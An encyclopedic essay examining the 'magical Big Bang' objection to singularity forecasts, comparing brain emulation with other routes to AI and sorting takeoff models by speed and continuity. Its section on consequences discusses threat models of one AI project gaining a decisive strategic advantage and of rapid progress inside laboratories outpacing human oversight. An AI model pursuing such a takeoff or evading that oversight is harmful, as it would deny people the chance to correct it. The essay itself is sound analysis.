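# Whether a singularity needs a sudden breakthrough: the "magical Big Bang" objection and models of gradual takeoff

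## Where the objection comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. The "magical Big Bang" objection is aimed at people who expect a singularity without anyone copying a human brain into a computer. The objector says that such copying is the only route to a singularity that anyone can lay out step by step, so these people must be counting on one sudden breakthrough that nobody can explain.

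The objection is informal and has no canonical text. It combines two complaints that can be made separately. "Magical" means that believers in a singularity have no account of how it would happen, and "Big Bang" means that it would have to happen all at once. Both complaints have roots in online arguments between 2008 and 2011, which use a few terms without explaining them.

### The singularity and the routes to it

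The oldest of these terms is "intelligence explosion." In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good asked what would follow if people built a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and so on at a rising pace. The argument doesn't depend on whether people built the first machine by copying a brain or by improving software gradually over eighty years.

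In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual word for what would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He expected such intelligence within about thirty years and listed four ways it might come about: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. He did not separately list scanning a brain and running the copy. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the novelist Ramez Naam starts from Vinge's essay and notes that the word's meaning has since shifted and weakened.

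The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicts that the singularity will happen in 2045, when, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him, people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created. The same text explains that the name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity, as 1/x does at zero. Here the function is the rate of progress. Like Kurzweil's, most versions of the singularity "involve bionic brain boosting", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*. A reader who first met the idea in one of these versions might understandably assume that it depends on engineering brains.

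People who run AI companies now use the word "singularity" to describe the present. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has argued the same since January. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagree, arguing that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Their test is close to Good's. Nobody built today's AI systems by copying a brain, so if Altman and Musk are even roughly right, the singularity has begun by a route that the objector regards as magic.

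Whole brain emulation, which many writers call uploading, means scanning a brain in detail and running a computer model of it that behaves as the original would. The philosophy paper *Everything and More* notes that supporters have proposed it as the most promising route to human-level AI, and even to superintelligence and immortality. The usual alternative is to create the software without copying a brain, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes as developing intelligent algorithms by hand. Developers today do less by hand than this suggests, because they train large networks on data and much of the structure forms during training. The objection depends on this division, since it treats brain emulation as an explained route and every other route as unexplained.

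Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Whether a takeoff happens and how long it lasts are separate questions, but popular accounts tend to treat them as one. An older version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* defined the singularity as the hypothesis that artificial superintelligence will "abruptly trigger runaway technological growth". Under that definition, anyone who expects a singularity must expect a sudden one.

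Enthusiasts for brain emulation also expected a fast singularity, so the objector cannot be separating the two routes on the grounds that one is slow. Econlib (2008) describes the economist Robin Hanson as believing that emulation is the path to the singularity. It quotes his estimate that another transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions would soon cut the world economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to between a week and a month.

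### Pixie dust and imaginable steps

The talk of magic began, in part, as a complaint about novels. In 2008 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross said that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and were plotting lazily, using the singularity as "a substitute for magic pixie dust" (quoted in Canavan 2008). The computer scientist Donald Knuth made a related point much later, in a passage that Willison (2023) posted. Novelists had written for decades about life after a singularity, but as far as Knuth knew, none had realised that a world of very slightly intelligent machines, available to millions of people at essentially no cost, would almost surely come first. Stories that open after the singularity can leave out the years of work before it, so readers who know the idea mainly from such stories may not have seen the steps leading up to it.

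The closest match to the objection's opening claim is a September 2010 comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The commenter asked whether anyone had a rough idea of how researchers would achieve AI, comparable to the existing roadmap for brain emulation. The commenter could imagine a "silver bullet" solution, but thought the field seemed "stubbornly gradual", advancing like much of engineering through steady refinement with few leaps. It was as if the problem were a large collection of separate challenges that required masses of training data and techniques that did not generalise well. The commenter found emulation more attractive because its steps were much easier to imagine.

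Someone working on AI replied that uploading was an enormously difficult engineering challenge, but that people could at least see in principle how to do it and recognise progress along the way, whereas those in AI did not yet agree on what counted as progress.

This argument has some merit, because a project with a checklist is easier to forecast than one without. But a good checklist mostly shows how clear the plan is, and it is weak evidence about which project will finish first. The commenter's own observation also weakens the objection. If AI progress is stubbornly gradual, a person who expects a singularity from AI may simply expect a great deal more gradual progress. Concluding that this person must be counting on a sudden breakthrough requires the further assumption that steady improvement of this sort could never add up to human-level intelligence. In 2010, the failure of AI techniques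 to generalise was a decent reason to believe that. It is a much weaker reason now that general-purpose language models handle many different tasks with one method.

The same commenter described emulation as a simple but world-changing achievement for which society seemed completely unprepared. On this account, the route whose steps people could imagine would also take everyone by surprise. The AI developer made fun of the idea that emulation would work the first time, and pictured the first uploads spending years mistaking photographs of their wives for hatstands while engineers reverted the previous day's bug fixes. Another forum participant applied the charge of magic to emulation itself. This person suspected that futurists imagine a complete working mind appearing in the computer and skip the work needed to put it there. The participant expected the first real attempt to be more like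 a simulated epileptic seizure, which engineers would then refine with immense difficulty.

### The exchange of June 2011

*Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, 2011) set off the main quarrel, and Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) drew attention to it on 22 June 2011. Stross granted that he could not disprove a "hard take-off", in which a human-equivalent AI "rapidly bootstraps itself to de-facto god-hood". He thought it unlikely, for a reason that has little to do with speed. He argued that on Vinge's programme people would reach superintelligent AI incrementally, by way of human-equivalent AI, and he doubted they would reach that earlier stage. In his view, human intelligence emerged from human physiology and lasted because it helped primates to survive, an advantage of little use to machines or to people who pay for machines to do work. He did not want,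 for example, a self-driving car that argued with him about the destination. He also expected ethical concerns about creating and deleting conscious software to hold research back.

He called uploading "not obviously impossible", although he predicted a holy war over it. Overall, he expected machines to become increasingly responsive to people's needs, without a hard take-off, a slow take-off or any other exponential outburst. Like the 2010 comment, the essay is more favorable to emulation than to human-like AI, but it does not accuse anyone of waiting for a sudden breakthrough.

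One of Stross's readers pointed out that he had considered whether self-improving AI was possible on a human template, but had left open whether it was possible in general. The reader doubted that it was, because increasing intelligence rapidly "without having a model to work from" sounded incredibly difficult and maybe impossible. A reply that appears to be Stross's own agreed. This exchange already contains most of the "magical Big Bang" objection, because without the brain as a model, rapid self-improvement looks like a leap with nothing to guide it.

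Stross also linked to a post by Hanson, which one of Stross's readers summarised as a case against a singularity through self-improving AI. Hanson said in *Stross on Singularity* that he was honoured by the link. Being confident in emulation but doubtful about self-improving AI is fairly close to the objector's view of the two routes. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, however, thought neither route was likely to lead to a singularity by 2045, in an article outlined in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*.

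The replies to Stross came quickly, and Discover was soon writing of a "furious debate". Michael Anissimov, a writer who promoted the idea of a singularity, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, answered that machine intelligence need not work like human intelligence or arise in the same way. They argued that engineers might find a way around what nobody understands about human thought. Alex Knapp, a writer at Forbes, disagreed in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011), which set out to take Stross's three topics one at a time and began with AI. In a passage that Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* reproduced, he called Anissimov's first point "just magical thinking". He argued that talk of a workaround misses the point, because many of the ways people think are unknown and nobody can yet quantify the difference between human and machine intelligence. He added that the intelligence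 of apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots differs from ours in kind as well as in level.

Knapp had a fair point that in 2011 there was a promise to work around the obstacle but no method for doing it. But his animal examples support the other side at least as much as his own. Octopuses evolved the ability to solve problems separately from us, and their nervous systems are very unlike ours. If intelligence has arisen more than once and in different forms, then copying the human form is not the only way to produce it. In this passage, Knapp objected only to the missing explanation and did not accuse Anissimov of expecting anything sudden.

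Anissimov's answer, as Futurismic reported it, did not rest on anything sudden either. He discussed Bayesian models of the brain, in which the brain updates its expectations by the rules of probability, and told Knapp and Stross that they should be "cheering on the incremental effort". Futurismic's writer, who professed to be agnostic, found that appeal out of character, and attributed Knapp's position to "neurological exceptionalism", the view that human consciousness depends on having a human body and is too complex to replicate in hardware alone. Knapp apologised for the words "magical thinking", which the same writer likened to a swear word in this company, but nobody showed any other sign of backing down.

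The position that the objection attacks appears most plainly in a LessWrong thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*. Its author proposes that superintelligence is plausible but that emulations of whole human brains would most likely become obsolete before anyone could make them. In this forecast, some teams build increasingly accurate models of brain tissue, while others borrow useful findings and drop the biological detail to save computing power. The two kinds of team work alongside each other for years, possibly decades, and some researchers move between them. The forecast may well be wrong, and its author relies on instinct at one important point, but it describes a series of mostly small steps and does not appeal to a single breakthrough.

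## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean in models of takeoff

The forecast in the LessWrong thread is gradual by any standard. Many other forecasts are harder to classify, because people use "sudden" to mean three different things. They may mean that the decisive idea comes unexpectedly, that AI abilities jump far above their earlier trend, or that the whole change takes very little calendar time.

An unexpected idea, a jump ahead of the trend, and a rapid takeoff can each happen without the others. If a student discovered an unexpected way of training AI systems that made training a tenth cheaper, that year's progress would still look much like the previous year's. If a company applied a hundred times more computing power than anyone before it to a well-known method, its system might leap ahead of the trend without any new idea. And a long series of small, expected improvements could happen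 within months if each one made the next quicker to find.

The people quoted in the previous section also differed in what they meant. The "silver bullet" that the LessWrong commenter could imagine in 2010 was an unexpected idea, whereas the "hard take-off" that Stross doubted in 2011 was mainly about how long takeoff would last. People who make the "magical Big Bang" objection attribute all three of an unexpected idea, a jump and a short takeoff to their opponents, so it helps to define each one separately.

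### Definitions by the clock and by the economy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes from the reading group on his book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but does not rule out a slow one.

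Bostrom's definition covers only the time after human-level AI. A takeoff that lasted an afternoon would count as fast even if it followed eighty years of work. The definition also doesn't specify whether progress during the takeoff is smooth or comes in one leap.

Other writers distinguish "hard" from "soft" takeoffs and divide the timescales differently. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a hard takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days and a soft one as taking perhaps many months or years, while noting that there is no precise boundary. A two-year takeoff would be soft by Sarma's description but moderate by Bostrom's.

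Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth instead. In his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in an article for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, compared with less than 5% at present if output doubles about every fifteen years, as Hanson estimates. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be an economic upheaval, and Bostrom would class one that lasted five years as moderate. It is slow in the sense that very fast growth comes before extremely fast growth, so people could notice the change before growth became extreme.

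Christiano is the best-known defender of the gradual view, but he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The article describes his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a fast takeoff.

Anyone with output figures can apply Christiano's test, at least afterwards. But it can give an odd result when AI starts out as a small part of the economy, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes. For example, suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After two years, total output has risen by only about 16%. Soon afterwards, total output doubles within a year, with no four-year doubling beforehand. The test classifies this takeoff as fast, even though the AI part of the economy grew at the same rate throughout.

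### Progress in the laboratory and change in the world

Bostrom's and Christiano's definitions can also conflict because AI may improve before anyone outside the laboratory uses it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the think tank RAND, therefore separates takeoff (how quickly AI improves) from diffusion (how quickly the economy adopts what AI can already do).

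A laboratory could make years of AI progress in months while most workplaces carried on as before, and people outside it would see little of this until the company released something. Businesses might also adopt a series of modest improvements so quickly that the economy changed a great deal without any dramatic advance in AI. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect a gradual takeoff generally think AI progress and economic change will stay closely connected, while those who expect a rapid one think one could happen quickly without the other.

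Sarma had drawn a similar distinction in his 2017 paper, where he argued that takeoff speed refers to how fast the intelligence of AI systems changes, not to the changes people perceive in the world around them. He blamed the confusion on the phrase "intelligence explosion", which makes people picture massive disruption by analogy with a physical explosion. The phrase "Big Bang" in the objection suggests the same analogy.

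Sarma then argued that if designers have given the systems human values and stable goals, a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information, insight and skill. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the designers having succeeded. A hard takeoff leaves the least time to discover whether they did, and Sarma himself says that a soft takeoff may give people opportunities to intervene when early systems have serious design flaws. His distinction between intelligence and its effects is sound even if one rejects the conclusion.

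### Jumps and smooth curves

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that the debate has shifted from whether AI progress will be fast or slow to whether it will be continuous or discontinuous. The essay describes a continuous takeoff as one in which abilities increase without sudden jumps as researchers invent one component technology after another. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and these S-shaped curves combine into one overall rise. Christiano expects years to pass between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI, but the takeoff would still be continuous if the gap were short.

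In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assume "approximate continuity", which roughly means that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They do not assume any limit on how much progress can happen in a given stretch of calendar time. They list acceleration as a separate assumption, and find it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so help to produce more and better AI systems, which would automate still more research.

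A model can consistently assume that AI improves gradually as computing power grows but suddenly over time. For example, every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training might improve AI systems by the same amount. At first each tenfold increase takes three years. Later, when AI systems do much of the work of designing and building computers, it takes three months. Progress is then twelve times as fast, but every step is the same size. A graph of ability against computing power would show a steady line, while a graph of ability against the date would bend sharply upwards.

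AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as a particular technological advance pushing some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would lead one to expect. It gives the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. If AI systems made a thousand small improvements in one month, the measure might end up decades ahead of its old trend, and annual figures would show a jump. But this would not count as a discontinuity under the definition, because no particular advance would have caused it.

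The two definitions also differ on the company that uses a hundred times more computing power than anyone before it. AI Impacts might count its system as a discontinuity, because it would be years ahead of the trend. The system would not contradict Shah and colleagues' assumption, though, because computing power jumped as well.

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel 2020) also separates two hypotheses about when a jump happens relative to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most intellectual work at roughly the human level. In "sudden emergence", AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a jump produces an extremely capable one. The "explosive aftermath" hypothesis concerns what happens once AGI exists. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* points out that it is often unclear which of these people mean by "hard takeoff". Good's argument is about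 the aftermath, since it starts from a machine that already surpasses people. The breakthrough in the "magical Big Bang" objection would have to come earlier and produce that machine.

### Four ways a takeoff could go

Speed and continuity can combine in four ways. In what follows, "fast" means within a few years at most.

Most people would call a slow and continuous takeoff gradual. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* predicts something close to this. It argues that no single level of ability has special significance, that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. As evidence, it notes that several prominent commentators had already described OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken, as a kind of AGI. The case shows how hard it is to agree on when Bostrom's clock should start, and if the commentators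 were right, AGI arrived without any obvious break in ordinary life.

A takeoff can also be fast and continuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the takeoff in researcher Tom Davidson's model to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson predicts that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. That would be one of the fastest changes in history, and it would need no single breakthrough. The model has not shown that such a takeoff will happen, but describing one without a missing step is enough to answer the "magical Big Bang" objection.

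The history of the world economy may contain two examples of changes that were both slow and discontinuous. Kokotajlo extended Christiano's test to the distant past and looked for any period in which output doubled without having doubled earlier over a period up to four times as long. He found that output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It had probably also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of agriculture, although it had never before doubled in as little as 24,000 years. Both changes were abrupt by Christiano's standard, although the later one took a thousand years and the earlier one six thousand.

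The estimates for such early dates are sparse, as Kokotajlo says himself, and too far apart to show whether a single step was responsible, but they do show that a trend can break without anyone alive noticing. For AI, a slow but discontinuous takeoff might begin with one unexpected insight that produces human-level AI years ahead of the trend. Progress might then slow because of what Sarma and colleagues call a persistent bottleneck, such as a shortage of hardware or data, or theoretical work that AI cannot easily speed up. On that view, a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligent AI.

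Finally, a takeoff can be both fast and discontinuous, which is what "magical Big Bang" describes. *Superintelligence 6* explains one way Bostrom says this might happen. If researchers found one last key insight when much else was ready, AI software could become very easy to improve, and the system might go from well below human ability to well above it in hardly any time. Even this jump would have an explanation, because the other parts would have accumulated over years before the insight made them useful.

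### Whether the word "singularity" implies a discontinuity

Someone could reply that a gradual singularity is impossible by definition. The strongest support comes from the computer scientist Amnon Eden. After studying accounts of the singularity with colleagues for several years, he concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that all careful accounts of a singularity by mid-century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

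Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history, which may last a few hours or be spread over decades. His main comparison is with a black hole. People before a singularity cannot foresee what comes after it, just as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. A spacecraft could cross such a boundary at a constant speed, so the comparison does not require a sudden change of pace. Eden also says that a graph of average intelligence might show a radical discontinuity if superintelligence emerged. That sense of the word is closer to a jump above the trend, but his definition doesn't require one, since it allows turning points that last for decades.

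*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) follows earlier work by Eden and his co-authors in defining a singularity hypothesis as one that names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. On this definition, the discontinuity results from a long period of accelerating growth and does not cause it. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, thinks its defenders have not justified the growth they assume. He is asking for evidence that the acceleration would last, which would make little sense as a reply to people who expected a single leap.

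Others define a singularity by acceleration alone, which is all that Good's argument requires. In Eden's account, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson compares systems by the energy that flows through them relative to their size, and places galaxies, living things and aeroplanes on one rising curve. He sees no reason to think that, on a cosmic scale, the arrival of superintelligence would matter more than the earlier appearance of other complex systems. Eden considers this a powerful argument against the singularity, which it is under his definition, since that requires a discontinuity. If acceleration alone is enough, Chaisson's account is compatible with a singularity and places it in a longer history.

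The two sides mostly disagree about where to apply a word. Neither side's definition requires an unexpected idea or a single leap in ability, so the objector cannot infer a "Big Bang" from the meaning of "singularity".

### What depends on the answer

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden affects how much warning people get. On the gradual view that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. Developers will release each improvement, and people will see its effects before the next major advance. On the rapid view, much of the acceleration could happen inside laboratories before it showed up in the economy. Economic statistics would then give little warning, and outsiders would need to know how much AI research the AI systems themselves were doing.

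A smooth takeoff can still be too fast for people to deal with. If warning signs appear every few weeks, a government that needs three years to pass a law will be too slow to act on most of them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues, without relying on a sudden jump, that the pace of change would leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error, because human institutions work on much longer timescales.

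The chance to correct mistakes depends on continuity as well as time. Shah and colleagues rely on approximate continuity because it lets them test their safety methods at each stage and find flaws that appear only as AI becomes more capable. It also lets them prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave much more powerful systems for later. If AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. A fast but continuous takeoff would still pass through the intermediate stages, but with less time at each. In that case, they suggest, AI systems may have to take over more of the safety work.

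The third practical question is whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a single AI project gains enormous power during the transition. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. In a ten-year takeoff, the rival can watch the leader and copy much of its work, but a one-week takeoff is over long before the rival reaches the same stage. A jump could have the same effect in a slower takeoff by giving one project a lead of several years overnight, which would last until the others discovered or stole the idea behind it.

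## Whether doing without brain emulation implies a sudden breakthrough

In full, the "magical Big Bang" objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Brain emulation offers a route to a singularity whose steps people already know.
2. Those who call emulation unnecessary offer no comparable route.
3. Whatever has no known route can arrive only through a sudden breakthrough.
4. Therefore, those who call emulation unnecessary rely on a sudden breakthrough.

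The first two premises are partly true, but the third is false, and the conclusion depends on it. The third premise also doesn't follow from the second, because one side in a debate may fail to describe a route that somebody else knows.

### How much of the emulation route people know

Emulation divides into three recognisable jobs, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists as scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a working model, and running the model on sufficiently powerful hardware. According to its summary of Bostrom, incremental progress could deliver all three by very roughly the middle of the century. *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) gives another reason to prefer emulation, that nature has already optimised the human brain so much. It expresses doubt that AI would get very far in the near term without using the brain, the one working model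 available, but adds that emulation might well take longer than fifty years.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the first premise in their October 2011 article against a singularity by 2045. They argued that writing the necessary software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that a "complexity brake" slows the growth of this understanding. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage in which they write that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

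Allen and Greaves applied the same reasoning to emulation. They said a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how everything works together. They reported that researchers had made hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons and had found each time that an adequate simulation also required a vast amount of knowledge about what the neurons do, how their connections change and how groups of them turn raw stimuli into information. If Allen and Greaves are right, emulation still requires that understanding, and much of the route the objector treats as explained remains unexplained.

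Hanson called this confused in *Allen & Greaves On Ems* on Overcoming Bias. He argued that people need to understand a system to know which details they can safely leave out, but not if they can include them all. Anyone can replay a recorded song without understanding music. Hanson expected computers to be powerful enough within a century to simulate whole brains from raw detail by brute force. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, likewise replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand.

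Hanson is right in principle, but his comparison with a song understates the difficulty. A microphone records sound as it happens, whereas the brain scans that Naam considers detailed enough to show a person's wiring are images of dead tissue. One machine cuts plastic-filled tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick, and a newer one uses an ion beam to strip away layers of 5 nanometres. Someone still has to work out from the images how each part would have behaved in a living brain. Naam believes that uploading is possible, but he points out that nobody knows how much detail is enough. He cites a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, about as many as he attributes to a cat's brain, that ran some 600 times slower than real time on an IBM supercomputer. Its simplified neurons had no receptors for drugs or neurotransmitters to act on. It also left out glial cells, which outnumber neurons and contribute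 to thought, and the electric fields through which neurons can affect one another without a synapse.

Hanson has a partial answer to this too. He argues that the brain's function is to process signals, and that a signal processor works only if its signals are largely independent of whatever else is happening in the material. Much of the biological detail should therefore be irrelevant. This is a good reason to expect a simplified model to work eventually, but researchers would still have to find out by experiment which details matter, so the middle step of the "known" route is still a research problem.

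### Why copying may stop at human level

Even a complete route to brain emulation would be only part of a route to a singularity. In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers divides the route into three stages: AI at the human level, "AI+", which exceeds it, and "AI++", which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice. He argues for each stage separately so that anyone who rejects a singularity has to say which premise they reject.

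He argues for the first stage mainly from emulation. For the second, he relies on extendible methods, which are ways of building intelligence that people or machines can improve to produce greater intelligence. If developers reached human-level AI by training a large network, for example, they might go further by training a larger one for longer. Copying a brain is not obviously extendible, because engineers can improve the method by making the copies more faithful, but a perfectly faithful copy of a person is only as intelligent as that person.

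An emulated engineer could still be extremely useful, since on faster hardware she might do a year's work in a week, and a company could run a thousand copies of her. But in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, and faster copies provide only the first. He lists uploading "and subsequent improvement" as a path to a singularity. The improvement is what takes AI past the human level, and scanning a brain would not show researchers how to achieve it. Chalmers suggests that theoretical understanding could come after emulation, once researchers can experiment easily on the emulated brain. This is plausible, but it relies on a future discovery that nobody can yet describe, and the objector criticizes others for relying on the same thing.

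The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs only a small extension, enough to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. The better system then does the designing, and the argument rests on the separate claim that more intelligent systems are correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. His reply answers McDermott's point about limits, and it also shows that his argument requires only a modest improvement to a working method to get past human level.

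### Routes that do not copy a brain

Writers on the singularity have named many routes besides brain emulation. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises Bostrom's five ways to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human thinking, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Hutter concentrates on software. Besides uploading, he lists programs that reason and plan from stored knowledge, artificial agents that learn from experience, self-evolving systems, and an "awakening" of the Internet. He thinks physical and biological limits probably rule out a singularity through drugs or genetic engineering.

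Naming the alternatives to brain emulation does not specify the steps they involve, and most of the objection about magic does apply to the idea that the Internet might wake up. Artificial evolution is much easier to specify. Evolution produced human intelligence once, so programmers could in principle simulate a similar process, selecting the most capable creatures in each generation until intelligence emerged. They could do this without understanding intelligence, but they would need an enormous amount of computing power, which Bostrom's rough calculation suggests will be out of reach for at least a century.

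A participant in the reading group worked through his figures. Repeating evolution would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one arithmetical operation per second for a year. Spending $500 billion on supercomputers would provide about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years. That is too little by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰, and the participant expected 35 years of better hardware to reduce the gap by a factor of only about 100,000. Engineers might need far less computation if they chose mutations more cleverly than nature does or tested each creature faster. Another participant pointed out that the estimate covers only the creatures' neurons and not the computation needed to test their intelligence, so it could be much too low.

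This route meets the objector's demand for known steps, and its steps are as small as possible. Its weakness is the resources it would take. According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software (understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch) and thought all three unlikely by 2045. They applied the complexity brake to the third way too, and one reader objected in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, a LessWrong thread about their article, that they were "too focused on replication of human intelligence as a prerequisite".

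The reader's criticism is fair, even though Allen and Greaves did mention the alternative. The brain's complexity makes it hard to explain, but someone building a different kind of system may not have to explain it. Hanson replied to their bird example by noting that people a century ago were far better at working out the principles of flight than at simulating birds in detail, so they built planes. Chalmers similarly suggests that learning and evolving systems might reach intelligence by a path quite unlike the human one, without their designers first fully understanding themselves.

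Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* gives a later, more specific reply to appeals to the brain's complexity. An imagined speaker argues that the key variables are a neural network's size and training time. In the speaker's view, developers should in principle be able to build human-level AI once they have enough computing power to train a network as large as the human brain for a human lifetime. The largest network at the time was about a thousandth of the brain's size. The speaker may be wrong about what a brain-sized network could do, but developers can measure both variables and increase them gradually, as they have since done.

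Experts also had routes other than emulation in mind. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose more than one from a list. The groups gave very similar answers except about brain emulation, which 0% of respondents from the 100 most-cited authors in AI chose, compared with 46% of respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence.

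The most-cited authors were presumably known for other methods, so the 0% may partly reflect loyalty to their own field. Respondents could choose several approaches, so the 46% of the conference group who chose emulation did not necessarily think it was necessary. The survey asked which kinds of research were promising, but did not ask respondents to describe the steps from there to human-level intelligence. On that narrower point, the second premise was reasonable when Allen and Greaves were writing, because none of the many proposals was both detailed and obviously affordable.

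### From an unknown route to a sudden arrival

Even if nobody knew any route, the third premise would still fail, because it infers the pace of events from what people know. For thousands of years, farmers improved wheat by saving seed from the best plants, without knowing about genes. No medieval farmer could have listed the steps to a modern harvest, yet higher yields did not depend on a single leap. Evolution is an even clearer case, since it produced human intelligence without anyone planning the route.

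Conversely, a project that people fully understand can still become useful suddenly. Engineers digging a railway tunnel from both ends may know the position of every metre in advance, but no train can pass through until they remove the last of the rock.

Some unexpected ideas will probably be necessary, and Allen and Greaves partly support the objector on this. In an extract in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe scientific progress as slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight" along the way. But they mean many flashes over many years, each of which might improve AI only slightly, and they used the point to argue that progress would not keep to Kurzweil's timetable. An unexpected idea is sudden in only one of the three senses, and it need not cause a jump in ability or a short takeoff.

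The word "unnecessary" causes a similar confusion. A doctor who tells a patient that surgery is unnecessary means that the patient can recover without it, perhaps through eight months of exercises. Likewise, someone who calls emulation unnecessary for a singularity claims only that an alternative exists. The alternative could be faster or slower than emulation, and this person might even expect emulation to come first.

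Chalmers holds almost exactly this combination of views. He gives emulation the leading role in his argument for human-level AI, but also accepts machine learning and artificial evolution as possible routes. His time limits are loose enough that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. He expects human-level AI "within centuries", and each later stage "within decades" of the one before, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of interest prevents it. He says tighter limits are possible, but his argument doesn't require them. He roughly guesses that emulation will take the rest of this century to simulate brain cells and their connections very well, another century for the remaining structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

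### Gradual progress without a singularity

The objector could repair the argument by replacing the third premise with the claim that steady improvement will never add up to a singularity. If that were true, only a leap could produce a singularity. The claim needs evidence, and some sceptics who expect progress to stay gradual have tried to supply it.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo accepts that computers help to improve computers, and says they have done so since the first compilers and circuit-design programs. But he argues that people have always automated intelligence in pieces. Machines took over arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting, and each of these abilities grew exponentially or faster for a time, though intelligence in general did not. Szabo expects automation to remain piecemeal because a modern economy rewards specialisation, so a machine built for one job would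 easily beat a general one in the market. He also argues that learning programs can learn about the world only as far as their simulations of it are accurate, which limits them mostly to fields such as circuit design. He expects every exponential curve to flatten as it approaches physical limits.

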